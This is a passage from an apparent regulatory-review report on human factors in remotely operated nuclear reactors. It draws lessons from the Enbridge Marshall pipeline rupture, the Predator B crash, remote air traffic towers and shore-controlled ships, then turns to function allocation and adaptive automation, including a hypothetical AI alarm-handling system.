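Hughes Green and colleagues suggest that remote operators' awareness may be different from that of local staff, but not necessarily worse. A good display can reveal a slow trend that nobody would notice on a walk through the plant. The applicant should therefore identify the cues that local staff would use to recognise each important fault, and show what replaces those cues at the remote centre.

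Delays are a separate problem. Suppose the water level in a vessel is falling by three percentage points a minute and readings reach the centre 40 seconds late. The display would be two points too high, but operators could learn to allow for that. A failed link is worse if the screen keeps showing the last value it received. If the link failed when the level was 50%, the display would still read 50% ten minutes later, when the true level was 20%. Operators may not question the steady reading because it is what they hope to see. Showing the age of each reading would help. Delayed feedback can also lead people to repeat commands. An operator who opens a valve by 5% and sees no change may send the same command again, opening it by 10% in total.

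*Evaluating Remote Operations for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control* (Alivisatos, 2023), a Berkeley doctoral thesis, describes a demonstration that produced a harmless example of such a delay. The reactor company Kairos Power has an electrically heated test unit in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that contains no nuclear fuel. From a room in Alameda, California, two company staff moved the unit's control rod in and out, ran it through automatic cycles and tried to enter values outside the permitted range. Two colleagues in Albuquerque stood by to take over, but the remote pair completed the whole procedure without their help. The two pairs talked by video call and over an audio link.

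One remote operator was concerned that the equipment responded late to commands. Data from the local control room showed the same delay, and Alivisatos attributed it to a programming error rather than to distance. Identical screens and a second crew made this comparison easy. At a plant with no local control room, the operator might not know whether the link, the software or the equipment was slow.

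The demonstration showed that people can send commands to reactor-like equipment in another state and see the results. It provides little evidence about how people perform under difficult conditions. The operators knew the system well, had rehearsed in several sessions and faced no fault, and nobody interrupted the link while they were working. One operator was reassured that the local team could take over at any moment, mainly because that team knew the system better.

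### When operators cannot tell whether the data are true

Operators can usually recognise a broken link if the display marks old readings. A cyber intrusion can be harder to recognise because the display may keep updating with plausible values.

Suppose security staff find an intruder in the server that passes data from six reactors to a remote centre. All six reactors look normal. The intruder may only have copied data, or may have recorded an hour of normal operation and be playing it back to the operators. Comparing readings would have exposed the drifting level sensor in the earlier example, but it would not expose a recording, because the recorded level, flows and valve position were all correct when recorded and so still agree with each other.

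If the operators order a shutdown through the same server, a message that the rods are in could also be false. Shutting down all six reactors might cut off a town's electricity unnecessarily, while waiting might leave a real fault uncorrected. Training can prepare operators for this choice, but they can't learn from it which readings are true. To find out, they need information that does not pass through the suspect equipment, such as a phone call from someone standing beside a gauge or a few measurements sent over a separate system.

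Hughes Green and colleagues recommend considering redundant communication networks so that people at the two sites do not lose contact in an emergency. A second network protects only against failures it does not share with the first. A second cable would keep the sites connected if the first were cut, but if both carried data from the same corrupted server, the operators would still receive false readings.

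Alivisatos proposes that automatic safety functions stay at the plant, separate from the control system, and that the plant check each command's source and the sender's authority to issue it. Keeping safety functions at the plant matters most, because a local protection system with its own sensors can still shut down the reactor when operators at the remote centre are deceived. The command checks protect the plant against someone posing as an operator. Operators need equivalent protection against data that only appear to come from the plant, and a reviewer should ask for both protections.

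### Handing control from one site to another

When a plant has both a remote centre and a local control room, the local crew can take over if the centre cannot operate the reactor, but they need a reliable way to do so. Both crews have to know who is in control, because they may send conflicting commands if each believes it is in control, and nobody acts if each believes the other is. Software can prevent conflicting commands by accepting them from only one room at a time, but it cannot ensure that the crew in that room knows it is in control.

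The crew taking over also needs to know what the automation has been doing. In the earlier feedwater example, "level steady at 50%" would have been an accurate handover message at 02:30, but it would have omitted that the valve was already 90% open. A better message would include each controller's output, what maintenance is under way and what the previous crew was about to do.

Even after a careful briefing, small differences between the two rooms can mislead the new crew. Hughes Green and colleagues warn that different colours, terms or ways of showing equipment status could cause this. The Kairos demonstration suggests that even identical screens may not prevent confusion. One of the remote operators was unsure whether a reading of 100% meant that the control rod was fully inserted or fully withdrawn. In a working reactor, inserting the rods stops the chain reaction and withdrawing them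 sustains it, so two people could agree on the reading but interpret it in opposite ways.

At the end of the demonstration, the local crew removed the remote room's ability to control the equipment. This showed that the transfer worked when everyone expected it. But a real transfer may be needed because the link has failed, and then the remote crew could not brief anyone. The local crew would have to take over a disturbed reactor with no account of the past half hour, and with little recent practice if the remote centre normally runs the plant. Bainbridge described the same problem with automation, but here the local crew lacks practice and recent knowledge of the plant because other people were running it.

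### Several reactors and few operators

A remote centre saves more money if one crew can run several reactors. Hughes Green and colleagues use "multiunit operation" for cases where operators run more than one reactor from one control room, wherever the reactors are, and "multisite operation" for cases where those reactors are at two or more sites. Reactors at different sites may differ in their equipment, weather and distance from emergency help, so an operator cannot assume that what worked at one will work at another.

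The operator's attention is the obvious limit. If one operator checks six reactors in turn and spends a minute on each, every reactor goes five minutes between checks. If an alarm at the first reactor occupies the operator for 15 minutes, the second goes 20 minutes without a check. A colleague could cover the other five, but only if the two have agreed in advance who takes over and when.

Operators can also send a command intended for one reactor to another. Identical displays let them use the same skills at every plant but make it easier to forget which plant is on the screen. Different layouts would make the plants easier to tell apart but would bring back the confusion over colours and terms. A reasonable compromise is to keep the meaning of every colour and control the same and display the plant's name prominently, especially when the operator confirms a command.

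In 2015 the NRC published an aid for reviewers of small modular reactors. It covers 30 possible human performance issues, several of which concern crews responsible for more than one reactor. One unit may be refuelling while another runs at full power, supposedly identical units may differ, builders may add a new unit while the others operate, and one event may disturb several units at once. The aid includes suggested questions for the applicant and a note that validation may need a simulator that covers several units, but no criteria for judging the answers.

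Alivisatos tested whether three people could run two plants from one room. She recruited 36 participants from Berkeley's nuclear engineering department and a local reactor company, most with little or no experience of plant operation. They worked in 18 pairs as reactor operators, and she played the senior operator in every trial. Some pairs ran one simulated plant with four reactors, and the others ran two, with one participant responsible for each plant. After about an hour of training, they started up a reactor, matched its output to demand, shut one down for maintenance and dealt with a fault, such as a loss of feedwater.

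Average ratings of mental demand and stress were fairly high in both groups and differed by only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Both groups strongly agreed that there were enough operators, though participants with two plants were somewhat more inclined to say that another crew member would have helped. Alivisatos concludes that three operators could potentially run two plants without much more stress than running one, though she does not consider the evidence conclusive.

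The ratings are weak evidence of safety. According to Alivisatos, every participant had a reactor shut down automatically while they were still reading the procedure that might have prevented it. In one trial, three of a plant's four reactors shut down after overheating. She plausibly attributes these problems to unfamiliar equipment, hard-to-read alarms and a simulator that ran faster than a real plant. But people who lost control of a reactor still reported having enough people, so an applicant should not use such opinions to justify its crew size.

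The study also did not test the hardest part of multisite supervision, which is noticing trouble at one site while dealing with another. In the two-plant trials, each participant looked after one plant. Only the senior operator had to divide attention between the two, and that was the researcher, who knew the scenarios. The whole team sat in one room, and the simulated plants had no slow links or differences in local conditions. The study is still a useful first comparison of two ways to divide the work.

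### Sending people to the reactor

If nobody works permanently at the plant, the centre has to send someone for any task it cannot do remotely. Kuula and colleagues describe mobile teams that would maintain reactors at several sites. Such teams reduce the total number of staff, but they take time to arrive and may not know the plant well. Where several small reactors stand side by side and look alike, a team member could start work on the wrong one.

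The centre and the visitor must therefore make sure they are talking about the same equipment. For example, before a technician opens an electrical cabinet, someone must confirm that the power to that cabinet is off. The experts suggested scanning a code on the equipment to confirm the location. They also wanted visitors to learn the site in advance and enter it with local staff, but an unstaffed plant has no one to accompany them.

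Travel matters most when the link is down. Suppose a plant has a local shutdown panel but no permanent staff, and someone must complete a shutdown at the panel within 60 minutes of the link failing.

| Step | Duration | Time since the link failed |
|---|---|---|
| The centre detects that the link has failed | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Operators try to reconnect | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| They call out a technician | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
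| The technician travels to the plant | 35 minutes | 55 minutes |
| The technician shuts down the reactor | 10 minutes | 65 minutes |

The shutdown finishes five minutes late even before the applicant adds any margin for traffic, snow or a locked gate. An analyst who timed only the work at the panel would have missed the problem.

Task analysis should reveal this failure because it compares the time an action requires with the time available. The staffing review should supply the travel time, since the NRC's staffing guidance covers travel and response times. Both reviews depend on the earlier list of important human actions. If the applicant has left the local shutdown off that list, perhaps because it expects the communication link to work, nobody may be required to compare the times. The reviewer should therefore check that the list includes actions that become necessary only when communication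 fails.

If one operator called the technician as soon as the centre detected the failure, while another tried to reconnect, the total would fall to 55 minutes. That leaves a margin of five minutes, which a short delay on the road could use up. Keeping a trained person at the site would remove the journey, but the developer would lose some of the savings that justified the remote centre. Alternatively, equipment at the plant could shut down the reactor automatically after, say, ten minutes without a link. People would no longer have to meet the deadline, but the town might lose power whenever a network fault lasted longer than that.

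The applicant may also want to count on actions that operators take from the centre. Hughes Green and colleagues note that NRC staff were still considering whether safety analyses should give credit for such actions, because losing the link could be a safety concern at a plant that needs its operators to mitigate an event.

### How far does the guidance reach?

Much of the existing guidance still applies when a plant is operated remotely. Hughes Green and colleagues see no obvious interface problem that requires a new approach, and they expect NUREG-0700 to be sufficient in many cases. This is reasonable, because alarms must be legible and controls clearly labelled wherever the operator sits. They make an exception for remote operators who supervise highly automated plants, where new kinds of interaction could cause new problems. This exception may apply often, because many of the plants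 that developers want to operate remotely will be highly automated.

They also expect the NRC's scaled review process to be sufficient for human factors programmes that include remote operation, since it is not limited to work inside the site boundary. The staffing guidance covers responsibility for several units and sites, and how staff will monitor the reactor from off-site facilities. A reviewer therefore has a basis for examining almost every problem described here, but no accepted standard for many of the answers, such as how many reactors two people can supervise or how long an unplanned transfer of control may take. Hughes Green and colleagues treat workload as an open question and say remote operation will need new approaches to teamwork and coordination. Remote plants also lack the decades of experience that conventional plants have used to refine their training, procedures and fatigue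 rules.

An earlier NRC document, from 2021, set out ground rules for whether remote operation could be feasible under regulation. It was a discussion paper without management or legal approval, so it does not bind anyone. Alivisatos summarises six of the rules:

- Developers must plan for remote operation from the start and cannot add it to a finished design.
- The NRC may have to change its regulations.
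- The design must deal early with data, communications and security.
- The automation and the plant's "minimal risk conditions", presumably states in which it can safely wait for help, should determine what remote operators do. Their duties should then determine how many operators and plants one centre can have.
- The NRC will have to decide how to train and license remote operators.
- A crew on site that can take control may be unavoidable.

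Alivisatos points out that developers would face most of these questions with any new digital control room, even one on site. The last rule is an exception because, if the NRC insisted on a crew at every reactor, it would rule out a remote centre without local staff and remove much of the economic reason for building one. A self-reliant design is the developer's best argument against such a requirement, but the developer would still have to explain who checks the equipment when operators at the centre cannot trust their data.

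The NRC's most recent research on the subject is a letter dated 13 April 2026, *Remote Operations for Advanced Reactors* (RIL 2026-01), whose subtitle refers to recommendations for guidance. Morrow and Hughes Green say that the letter covers centralised control centres and the division of duties between on-site and off-site staff, and that it identifies the main human factors challenges. Their article and the NRC's list of research letters do not give the recommendations or show whether the letter proposes criteria for workload or transfers of control.

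Developers have shown interest in remote operation, but it has not become an established licensing option. Alivisatos reported in 2023 that TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos Power were all considering some form of remote control room. The NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* slides (February 2026) list remote and autonomous operation among the regulatory considerations the agency anticipates. Neither source names a company that has applied for or received NRC permission to operate a commercial reactor remotely.

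## What have other industries learned from remote supervision?

A company that wants to run a US reactor from an off-site centre has no predecessor plant to study. Hughes Green and colleagues expect it to need lessons from "surrogate" industries instead. Paese, a consultant to the nuclear industry, suggests looking at NASA, oil and gas, autonomous ships and air traffic control in the slides *Human Factors Engineering in Advanced Plants*.

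Accident investigations and trials provide different kinds of evidence. An investigation shows how trained people lost control of a real system, including through habits that took years to form, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates the shifts on which the same people coped. A trial can compare the number of errors under two arrangements, but it is short, the participants know they are being watched, and nothing real is at stake.

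### Seventeen hours at Marshall

In 2010 the Canadian company Enbridge ran Line 6B, an oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. On 25 July the pipeline burst near Marshall, and staff at the control centre did not realise it for more than 17 hours. This account comes from *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

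The staff mistook the rupture for column separation, in which a vapour bubble forms at low pressure and leaves a gap in the oil. The two look alike on a screen because pressure is low and oil seems to be missing in both. Operators close the gap by pumping in more oil, but if the pipe has ruptured, this spills more oil. Enbridge also had leak-detection software that compared expected with measured flow, and specialist analysts who interpreted its alarms.

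| Eastern time | Events | Response at the control centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipeline bursts during a planned shutdown. The Marshall pump station stops automatically and several alarms appear. | The operator attributes the alarms to the shutdown. |
| 6:03 p.m. | The software signals a large leak. The alarm clears once the oil stops flowing. | An analyst blames column separation. |
| 8:00–8:30 p.m. | The second shift takes over. | The new operator hears nothing about the alarms. |
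| 9:25 p.m. | A resident reports a strong smell. Firefighters search but find no source. | Nobody tells the control centre. |
| 4:04–5:03 a.m. | The operator restarts the line, and the leak alarms return. | A second analyst blames column separation. |
| 7:20–7:52 a.m. | The operator restarts the line again. Pressure beyond Marshall barely rises. | A supervisor had approved the restart after the analyst called the alarms false. |
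| 10:16 a.m. | The third shift asks a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. | The manager sees no need and agrees to a third restart. |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker phones to report oil in a creek. | Staff close the valves on either side of the rupture a minute later. |

About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81% of it pumped in during the two restarts. Around 320 people reported symptoms, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB published its findings.

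The operator on the second shift did suspect a leak. During the first restart he told a colleague that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking", and after the second he said that something felt wrong. He had the authority to stop pumping, but he, the shift leads and the supervisor all deferred to the analyst, whose job was to assess the alarm, not to decide whether to restart the line. The analyst later told investigators that checking the pressures for a leak was the operator's job, so each could assume that someone else was responsible for ruling out a leak.

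Past experience made column separation a plausible explanation, though it was wrong. The analyst said three of the five calls on a typical shift turned out to be column separation. But such alarms were rare on Line 6B, and the land around Marshall is too flat for column separation to be likely. The staff had records of both facts but did not check them.

They also had figures that pointed to a leak. Near the end of the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the receiving terminal had collected only 71,062 gallons since pumping began. Even half an hour at that rate would have put 198,000 gallons into the line. One of Enbridge's procedures required operators to treat a difference of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

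Enbridge had made the same mistake before. In 1991 its staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments for the signs of a rupture in Minnesota and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company responded with a rule that operators must shut down a line if they cannot explain an abnormal condition within ten minutes. By 2010 operators were used to exceeding the limit. During the first restart, a shift lead relied on an unapproved draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to refill the line had passed.

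According to The Tyee (2012), an Enbridge vice president testified ten days before the spill that the control centre's response "can be almost instantaneous". The equipment did respond quickly, and staff closed the valves within about a minute of the phone call. The delay was in recognising the rupture, as it was for the operator in the earlier feedwater example.

The regional manager took the lack of calls as evidence that the pipeline had not burst, reasoning that someone would have smelled a leak and called. Residents had been calling the emergency services all night, but nobody had passed their reports to Enbridge.

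### What changed for pipeline control rooms

Enbridge reinforced the ten-minute rule, banned staff from overriding approved procedures and gave on-call managers specific questions to ask. It also added flow meters so the software could locate imbalances more precisely. The NTSB issued 19 new recommendations, eight of them to the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). One of the 19 called for team training, because Enbridge had trained its operators, analysts and supervisors separately, and its training simulators did not include the leak-detection alarms.

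PHMSA issued the US control-room management rule in December 2009, before Marshall, but the rule addresses many of the same problems. Its main compliance deadlines fell afterwards, in 2011 and 2012. The oil pipeline version, Section 195.446 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires companies to define each controller's authority, record shift handovers, limit fatigue, and train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions. Companies must also check every month for false or suppressed safety alarms, and review every year whether controllers have enough time to respond to alarms.

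In 2017, PHMSA added requirements that controllers train together with the people they would work with in an emergency, and that companies define the role and qualifications of anyone who can direct or overrule a controller. At Marshall, the second requirement would have required Enbridge to define what the on-call supervisor needed to know to approve a restart. It might not have covered the analyst, who had no formal power to overrule anyone but whose opinion decided the matter.

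A recorded handover could have alerted the second shift to the first leak alarm. But the rule depends heavily on written procedures, and Enbridge already had one that would have stopped the first restart after ten minutes if operators had followed it. A nuclear reviewer can use the rule's topics as questions for an off-site centre, but should also ask what would make operators follow the procedures when a harmless explanation seems obvious.

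### A lever with two functions

US Customs and Border Protection used the Predator B, a large uncrewed aircraft, to watch the Mexican border. In 2006 its pilots, who worked for the manufacturer General Atomics, flew it from a ground station in Arizona with two nearly identical consoles. On the pilot's console, one lever turned the fuel supply on in the forward position and off in the middle position. On the second console, where an agent operated the camera, the corresponding lever adjusted the lens opening and normally sat in the middle.

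If the pilot's console failed, the second console could take over the flight, and its lever would then control the fuel. A checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching.

Early on 25 April, the pilot's screen froze, and he hurried to the other console without using the checklist. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reports that control passed to the second console at 3:32:57, with its lever in the "off" position, and that a warning that the engine had stopped appeared four seconds later.

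The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The main display on the camera console was not showing engine data, and the ground station used the same tone for every warning. A technician heard the tone but thought it meant a satellite link had dropped.

The pilot and technician thought the second console had frozen too, so they cut the radio link. This should have made the aircraft climb and follow a preset route until they regained contact, but it couldn't climb without an engine. It had also switched off its satellite link to save battery power, and it soon sank too low for the ground station's radio signal to reach it. It crashed at about 3:50 within 100 yards of a house, injuring no one.

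The second console worked normally throughout. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the border agency, the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised that it had stopped.

According to the NTSB, the probable causes were the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. The pilot had 519 hours on an earlier Predator, which had no such lever, but only 27 on this model, and his training records listed no practice in switching consoles. The consoles had frozen 16 times since the previous December. Staff treated this as routine and restarted the system each time without finding the cause. In 2004 the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft had stopped after a switch between operating positions, but that crew restarted it.

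Carrigan, Long and colleagues applied a standard method for classifying human error in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* and found many underlying problems that the NTSB had not addressed. Two competent analyses of the same accident can therefore suggest different remedies. An applicant that reads only the NTSB's probable cause might promise better checklist training, when the more dependable remedy is to ensure that a lever used to set a camera cannot also cut off an engine.

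The NTSB's letter made 17 recommendations to the border agency, including design changes to protect against accidental engine shutdown and provide distinct warnings in order of urgency, as well as training in emergency procedures and a backup pilot. By then the agency had strengthened its policies, procedures and training. Designers had also proposed blocking any transfer of control while the lever positions did not match, but the NTSB could not judge the change because the agency and manufacturer had not released the details.

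Blocking a transfer is also risky, because if the first console has failed completely, nobody may be able to take control. Process plants often use "bumpless transfer" instead, in which the new controller starts from the current output and changes it only when someone gives a new command. A reviewer should ask which approach an off-site centre uses and see it tested with the controls on the two consoles deliberately set differently.

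### One controller, several airports

In a remote tower, cameras and screens replace the controller's view from the airport window. The first to enter service, in Sweden in 2015, let controllers in Sundsvall direct traffic at Örnsköldsvik. When each controller handles one airport, the job remains fairly familiar. Savings and uncertainty are both larger when one controller serves several airports at once.

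Hughes Green and colleagues cite Moehlenbrink, Papenfuß and Jakobi's 2012 study of a remote tower centre as evidence that supervising several locations at once creates significant workload challenges. They draw the same conclusion from research on ships, but do not work out how many airports or ships one person can safely supervise. An applicant therefore could not use this evidence to justify assigning six reactors to two operators.

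Even a well-supported ratio of airports to controllers would be hard to apply to reactors. Controllers know roughly when most aircraft will arrive and can delay some so that two airports are not busy at once. Reactor operators cannot postpone a fault at one plant until they have dealt with another. They also have far less to do in a normal hour, so a comparison of average workload would make supervising six reactors look easy. The applicant should test the worst hour it can reasonably expect, perhaps with a fault at one reactor, a misleading sensor at another and a routine call about a third.

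### Ships and platforms run from shore

Shipping companies also have to decide when to keep people on site. A review of several industries by Skraaning, Jamieson and Guanoluisa (2020), summarised by Hughes Green and colleagues, suggests that transfers between remote and local control are particularly difficult. Remote piloting was typical in open water, where conditions change slowly and predictably. Near shore, where traffic is heavy and events happen quickly, skilled crews on board did most of the work together.

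A reactor developer could follow the same pattern by running steady operation from the centre and sending a crew for start-up, refuelling and major maintenance. This would work for planned activities, but a reactor fault may occur without warning, unlike a ship's approach to the coast. An applicant who relies on a local crew for difficult conditions therefore has to explain who handles unexpected ones until that crew arrives.

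An offshore oil and gas platform resembles a process plant. Hughes Green and colleagues describe onshore centres whose staff shut down equipment, adjust control settings and acknowledge alarms on platforms at sea. Companies with such centres trust remote staff to control hazardous equipment. A reviewer would need to know how many people remain on the platform, and what they do when the link to shore fails, before treating this arrangement as a precedent for an unstaffed reactor.

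The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for ships that operate autonomously or under remote control. Its 2025 timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026, a period of learning from its use, and a mandatory code in force from January 2032. An applicant that cites the code should say which version it means and whether that version is mandatory.

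While preparing the code, IMO working groups agreed that every such ship must have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master can be off the ship but must have the means to intervene. This resembles Part 53's requirements that someone always be responsible for the reactor and that operators be able to shut it down from wherever they work. In both industries, having the means to intervene is not enough. The staff at Marshall could close the valves within about a minute but left them open for most of an hour during the first restart.

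### Does the lesson transfer to a reactor?

Four comparisons help a reviewer decide how much another industry's experience says about a plant. The last row describes the invented microreactor from earlier.

| Case | Speed of the hazard | Safe state | Units supervised | Reliance on communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall pipeline | Hours | Stop the pumps and close the valves | At least four pipelines for the first operator | High, but most data kept arriving |
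| Predator B | Seconds to lose the engine, minutes to lose contact | None in flight without an engine | One aircraft | High, and the link was lost |
| Remote towers | Seconds to minutes | Aircraft hold or divert while fuel lasts | One or several airports | High for video and radio |
| Ships run from shore | Minutes near the coast, often longer at sea | Stop or anchor where depth and traffic allow | One or several ships | High unless a crew is on board |
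| Invented microreactor | Probably hours, if the safety claims hold | Shutdown with passive cooling | Six reactors for two operators | High for monitoring, low for protection |

The lessons of the Marshall pipeline rupture apply well to reactors. The operators had plenty of time, a simple safe action and a mostly working data link, yet still failed to act, so a slow hazard and a shutdown button do not by themselves guarantee a good response. Reactor operators could make the same kind of mistake if a dangerous fault looks like a familiar nuisance. The consequences would probably differ, though. A reactor's protection system can act without operators, whereas isolating the pipeline depended on people recognising the rupture. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a reactor still needs cooling, while closing the pipeline's valves was enough to stop most of the oil.

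The Predator moves fast and has no safe state, so it is a poor comparison for a slow reactor, though a closer one for a chemical process that can run out of control within minutes. The design error is more broadly relevant, because any two control stations can have different values for the same setting when one takes over from the other.

The failed lost-link routine relied on the engine, and the crew had triggered it because of trouble caused by the stopped engine. If a power failure at a reactor site cuts the data link, the plant's automatic response should not depend on that power supply. The applicant should test that response during the faults most likely to trigger it, not just by unplugging the network at a plant that is otherwise working normally.

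The number of airports or ships that one person can supervise should not be applied to reactors without new tests, because both jobs differ from reactor supervision in how often people act and how much warning they get. People supervising reactors at several sites would also have difficulty dividing their attention, which gives a reviewer good reason to ask for those tests.

### When there is no predecessor plant

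Part 53 includes a requirement on operating experience, which the NRC lists among the primary subjects of a human factors review. An off-site centre has no similar earlier plant to study, so searching for relevant experience by task makes more sense. The best precedent may come from aviation for a transfer of control, and from pipelines for a misleading alarm.

Take the low airflow reading in the invented microreactor's cooling duct, which could mean a faulty sensor or a blockage. An applicant could apply the Marshall evidence in four steps:

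1. Describe the failure without the details of the industry. At Marshall, staff explained a dangerous reading by a familiar, harmless cause, and nobody had the clear task of ruling out the dangerous one.
2. Find where it could happen at the new plant. If airflow sensors often fail, operators may assume that this one has failed too.
3. Choose a remedy that does not rely on the operator's first guess. This could be a second sensor of a different type, or a time limit after which the reactor shuts down unless someone has inspected the duct.
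4. Test the remedy with a crew that has seen several false readings and then faces a real blockage.

The reviewer would check each step and record any difference that weakens the comparison. For example, if the duct can stay blocked for days without the fuel overheating, a long time limit may be enough.

Failures in other industries should carry more weight than successes. A single accident is enough to raise a question about a new plant if the same chain of events could occur there. A successful record can settle the question only if the other industry's hazards develop at least as quickly, its safe state is at least as hard to reach, its operators have at least as heavy a workload, and its communications are at least as likely to fail. The applicant would also have to show how many hours of operation the record covers and how many faults occurred in that time.

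The reviewer should also ask how the applicant will keep each lesson in use. In 2009, Enbridge could have shown a reviewer that it had studied its 1991 accident, identified the cause and adopted a rule to address it. That record would have looked complete, but asking a few operators how they handled column separation might have revealed that they no longer followed the ten-minute limit.

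## Can function allocation and task analysis describe shared human and AI work?

At Marshall, the pipeline operator and the alarm analyst could each assume that the other was ruling out a leak. Function allocation should prevent such gaps by assigning every necessary plant function to people, automation or plant features. Task analysis then identifies what people need in order to do their share. Both methods work well when the division of work stays the same, less well when people and an AI system share a task, and worst when the division changes during a shift.

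### From a plant function to a task

A burst steam generator tube shows how function allocation and task analysis work together. In a pressurised water reactor, thin tubes carry hot, slightly radioactive water through each steam generator. If a tube bursts, this water enters the steam system and some of it could escape outside.

The analyst starts with a goal, such as keeping radioactive material inside the plant, and identifies the functions that serve it, including isolating the damaged steam generator. The analyst then decides who or what performs each function. In Dickerson and colleagues' example of this event, automation shuts down the reactor, with the operator as backup. The operator follows a procedure to isolate the steam generator, and natural circulation moves water over the fuel without anyone controlling it.

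Task analysis takes the operator's share and asks what each step depends on. For closing the steam valve on the damaged generator, it might produce the following (the times are invented):

| What the task needs | Result of the analysis |
|---|---|
| Information | Radiation and water level for each steam generator, to show which one is leaking |
| Control | The switch for that generator's steam valve |
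| Feedback | An indication that the valve has actually closed |
| Time | Three minutes to identify the generator and one to close the valve |
| Protection against error | Labels that make it hard to close the wrong valve |

The allocation affects which tasks the analyst looks for. Dickerson and colleagues call natural circulation an inherent safety characteristic in this example, but elsewhere they list it among the forces that passive safety features use. An inherent characteristic works without equipment, whereas a passive cooling loop depends on equipment and can fail if a technician leaves a valve closed after maintenance. An analyst who labels natural circulation as inherent might never examine the technician's task.

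### What Fitts's list leaves out

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared the abilities of people and machines in a report on air traffic control. He thought people were better at recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, while machines were better at fast responses, repetitive work and calculation. A designer could use this list to give each task to whichever was better at it.

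Dickerson and colleagues found that few papers published since 1983 mention the list by name, though many still follow its reasoning. Most would give routine work and detection to machines and leave decisions to people. The main technical basis for the function allocation section of the NRC's own guidance, NUREG-0711, is also old: a literature review from the early 1980s.

Machine learning has made parts of the list out of date, since software can now recognise many patterns better than people can. The list's main weakness is that it compares abilities one task at a time, and updating it would not fix this. Giving a task to a machine creates new work for people, who must monitor the machine, coordinate their own actions with it and take over when it fails. This work arises only after the designer has divided the tasks, so a list of the original tasks cannot include it.

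Some designers skip even the comparison and leave people with whatever they could not automate, as Bainbridge described. In *Adaptive Automation*, a study for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) call this the worst approach to allocation because the leftover tasks may not suit the operators' abilities or make sense together as a job.

Task analysis can describe work shared by humans and AI, but this takes more effort than describing a valve operation. An NRC research letter on task analysis notes that automation is shifting work away from physical actions that an observer can easily see. For example, it is much harder to time an operator becoming suspicious of a normal-looking reading than to time one reaching for a switch.

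If an analyst lists "monitor the AI" as a single task, the display designer has almost nothing to work with. A useful analysis would specify what a wrong output looks like, which independent reading would expose it, how often the operator should check that reading, and how long an operator with other work to do would take to notice the problem.

The NRC warns its reviewers that applicants may lack the task analysis needed to identify such work. In a highly automated plant, the important human actions could include detecting that automation has degraded and starting its backup. Passive cooling makes monitoring harder because it may give no clear signal that it has started, and its flow rates are often too low to verify easily.

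### When the division of work changes

In adaptive automation, the division of work changes while the plant is running. The system might take over some tasks when operators are overloaded and return them when the operators have too little to do. Each possible division is called a configuration, and the condition that causes a change is a trigger.

A trigger can be an operator's command, a measurement of the operator's state such as heart rate, a decline in the operator's performance, a change in the system, a specific event, or a combination of these. Dickerson and colleagues describe a performance-based method for assembly work. If the human assembler slows down or makes too many errors, a robot takes on more of the tasks until the person recovers.

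O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. It also helped them recognise and recover from automation failures, although the research on this was limited. Of the 123 sources Dickerson and colleagues reviewed, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop, and all 111 favoured a changing division of work over a fixed one.

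This agreement does not show how large the benefit is or whether it holds for reactor crews, because Dickerson and colleagues classified methods and recommendations but did not combine the results of experiments. The papers they reviewed also overwhelmingly recommended a moderate level of automation, the kind of advice that Jamieson and Skraaning distrust.

Most of the papers recommended letting the operator decide when the division of work changes, partly to avoid surprises. But an overloaded operator must then notice the overload and find time to ask for help. An automatic trigger removes that burden but can change an operator's job without their asking.

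### What the NRC's guidance can judge

In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes judged whether each relevant criterion in NUREG-0711 and NUREG-0700 was sufficient for reviewing an adaptive system, sufficient only at a high level, or insufficient.

| What the reviewer has to judge | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether operators know who is doing what | Sufficient | Displays should show current roles, warn of a change, give its cause and confirm it |
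| Whether operators can detect a failure | Sufficient | General guidance on degraded equipment applies |
| Which situations to include in validation | Sufficient | The sample already covers automation failures and manual takeovers |
| The operators' overall role | Insufficient | The criterion assumes that the role stays the same |
| How many configurations to have, and how long each should last | Insufficient | The main criteria do not cover either |
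| Which triggers to use, and at what threshold | Insufficient | The main criteria do not cover either |
| Which operator tasks to measure in validation | Insufficient | The main tasks change with the configuration |

The guidance therefore helps reviewers judge whether operators can see a change much more than whether the change is a good idea. An appendix to NUREG-0700 warns that switching can disrupt operators' work but does not specify how much switching is acceptable. Higgins and colleagues examined Revision 3, and the NRC published Revision 4 in January 2026.

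The number of configurations matters because operators have to cope with changes between configurations as well as the configurations themselves. Two configurations allow two changes, one in each direction, while five allow 20 if the system can move directly between any two. Training and testing crews on all 20 would be a large job.

NUREG-0700 says designers should define the roles in advance. Operators can then train for each configuration, but may find that none fits the situation exactly. Higgins and colleagues think the guideline should also recognise the benefit of letting operators adjust the roles as they work. The existing wording gives reviewers a useful limit on AI, because a learned system that invented new ways of dividing the work during operation would not meet the guideline.

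### An AI that hands back the alarms

Older control rooms have up to 2,500 alarms, according to NRC slides. Suppose a plant's owner installs an AI system that takes over alarm handling when more than ten alarms arrive in a minute. It acknowledges the alarms, groups them and shows the crew one line per group. The designers want people in charge during a transient, a rapid change in plant conditions, so the system returns all alarms to the crew if the reactor shuts down automatically.

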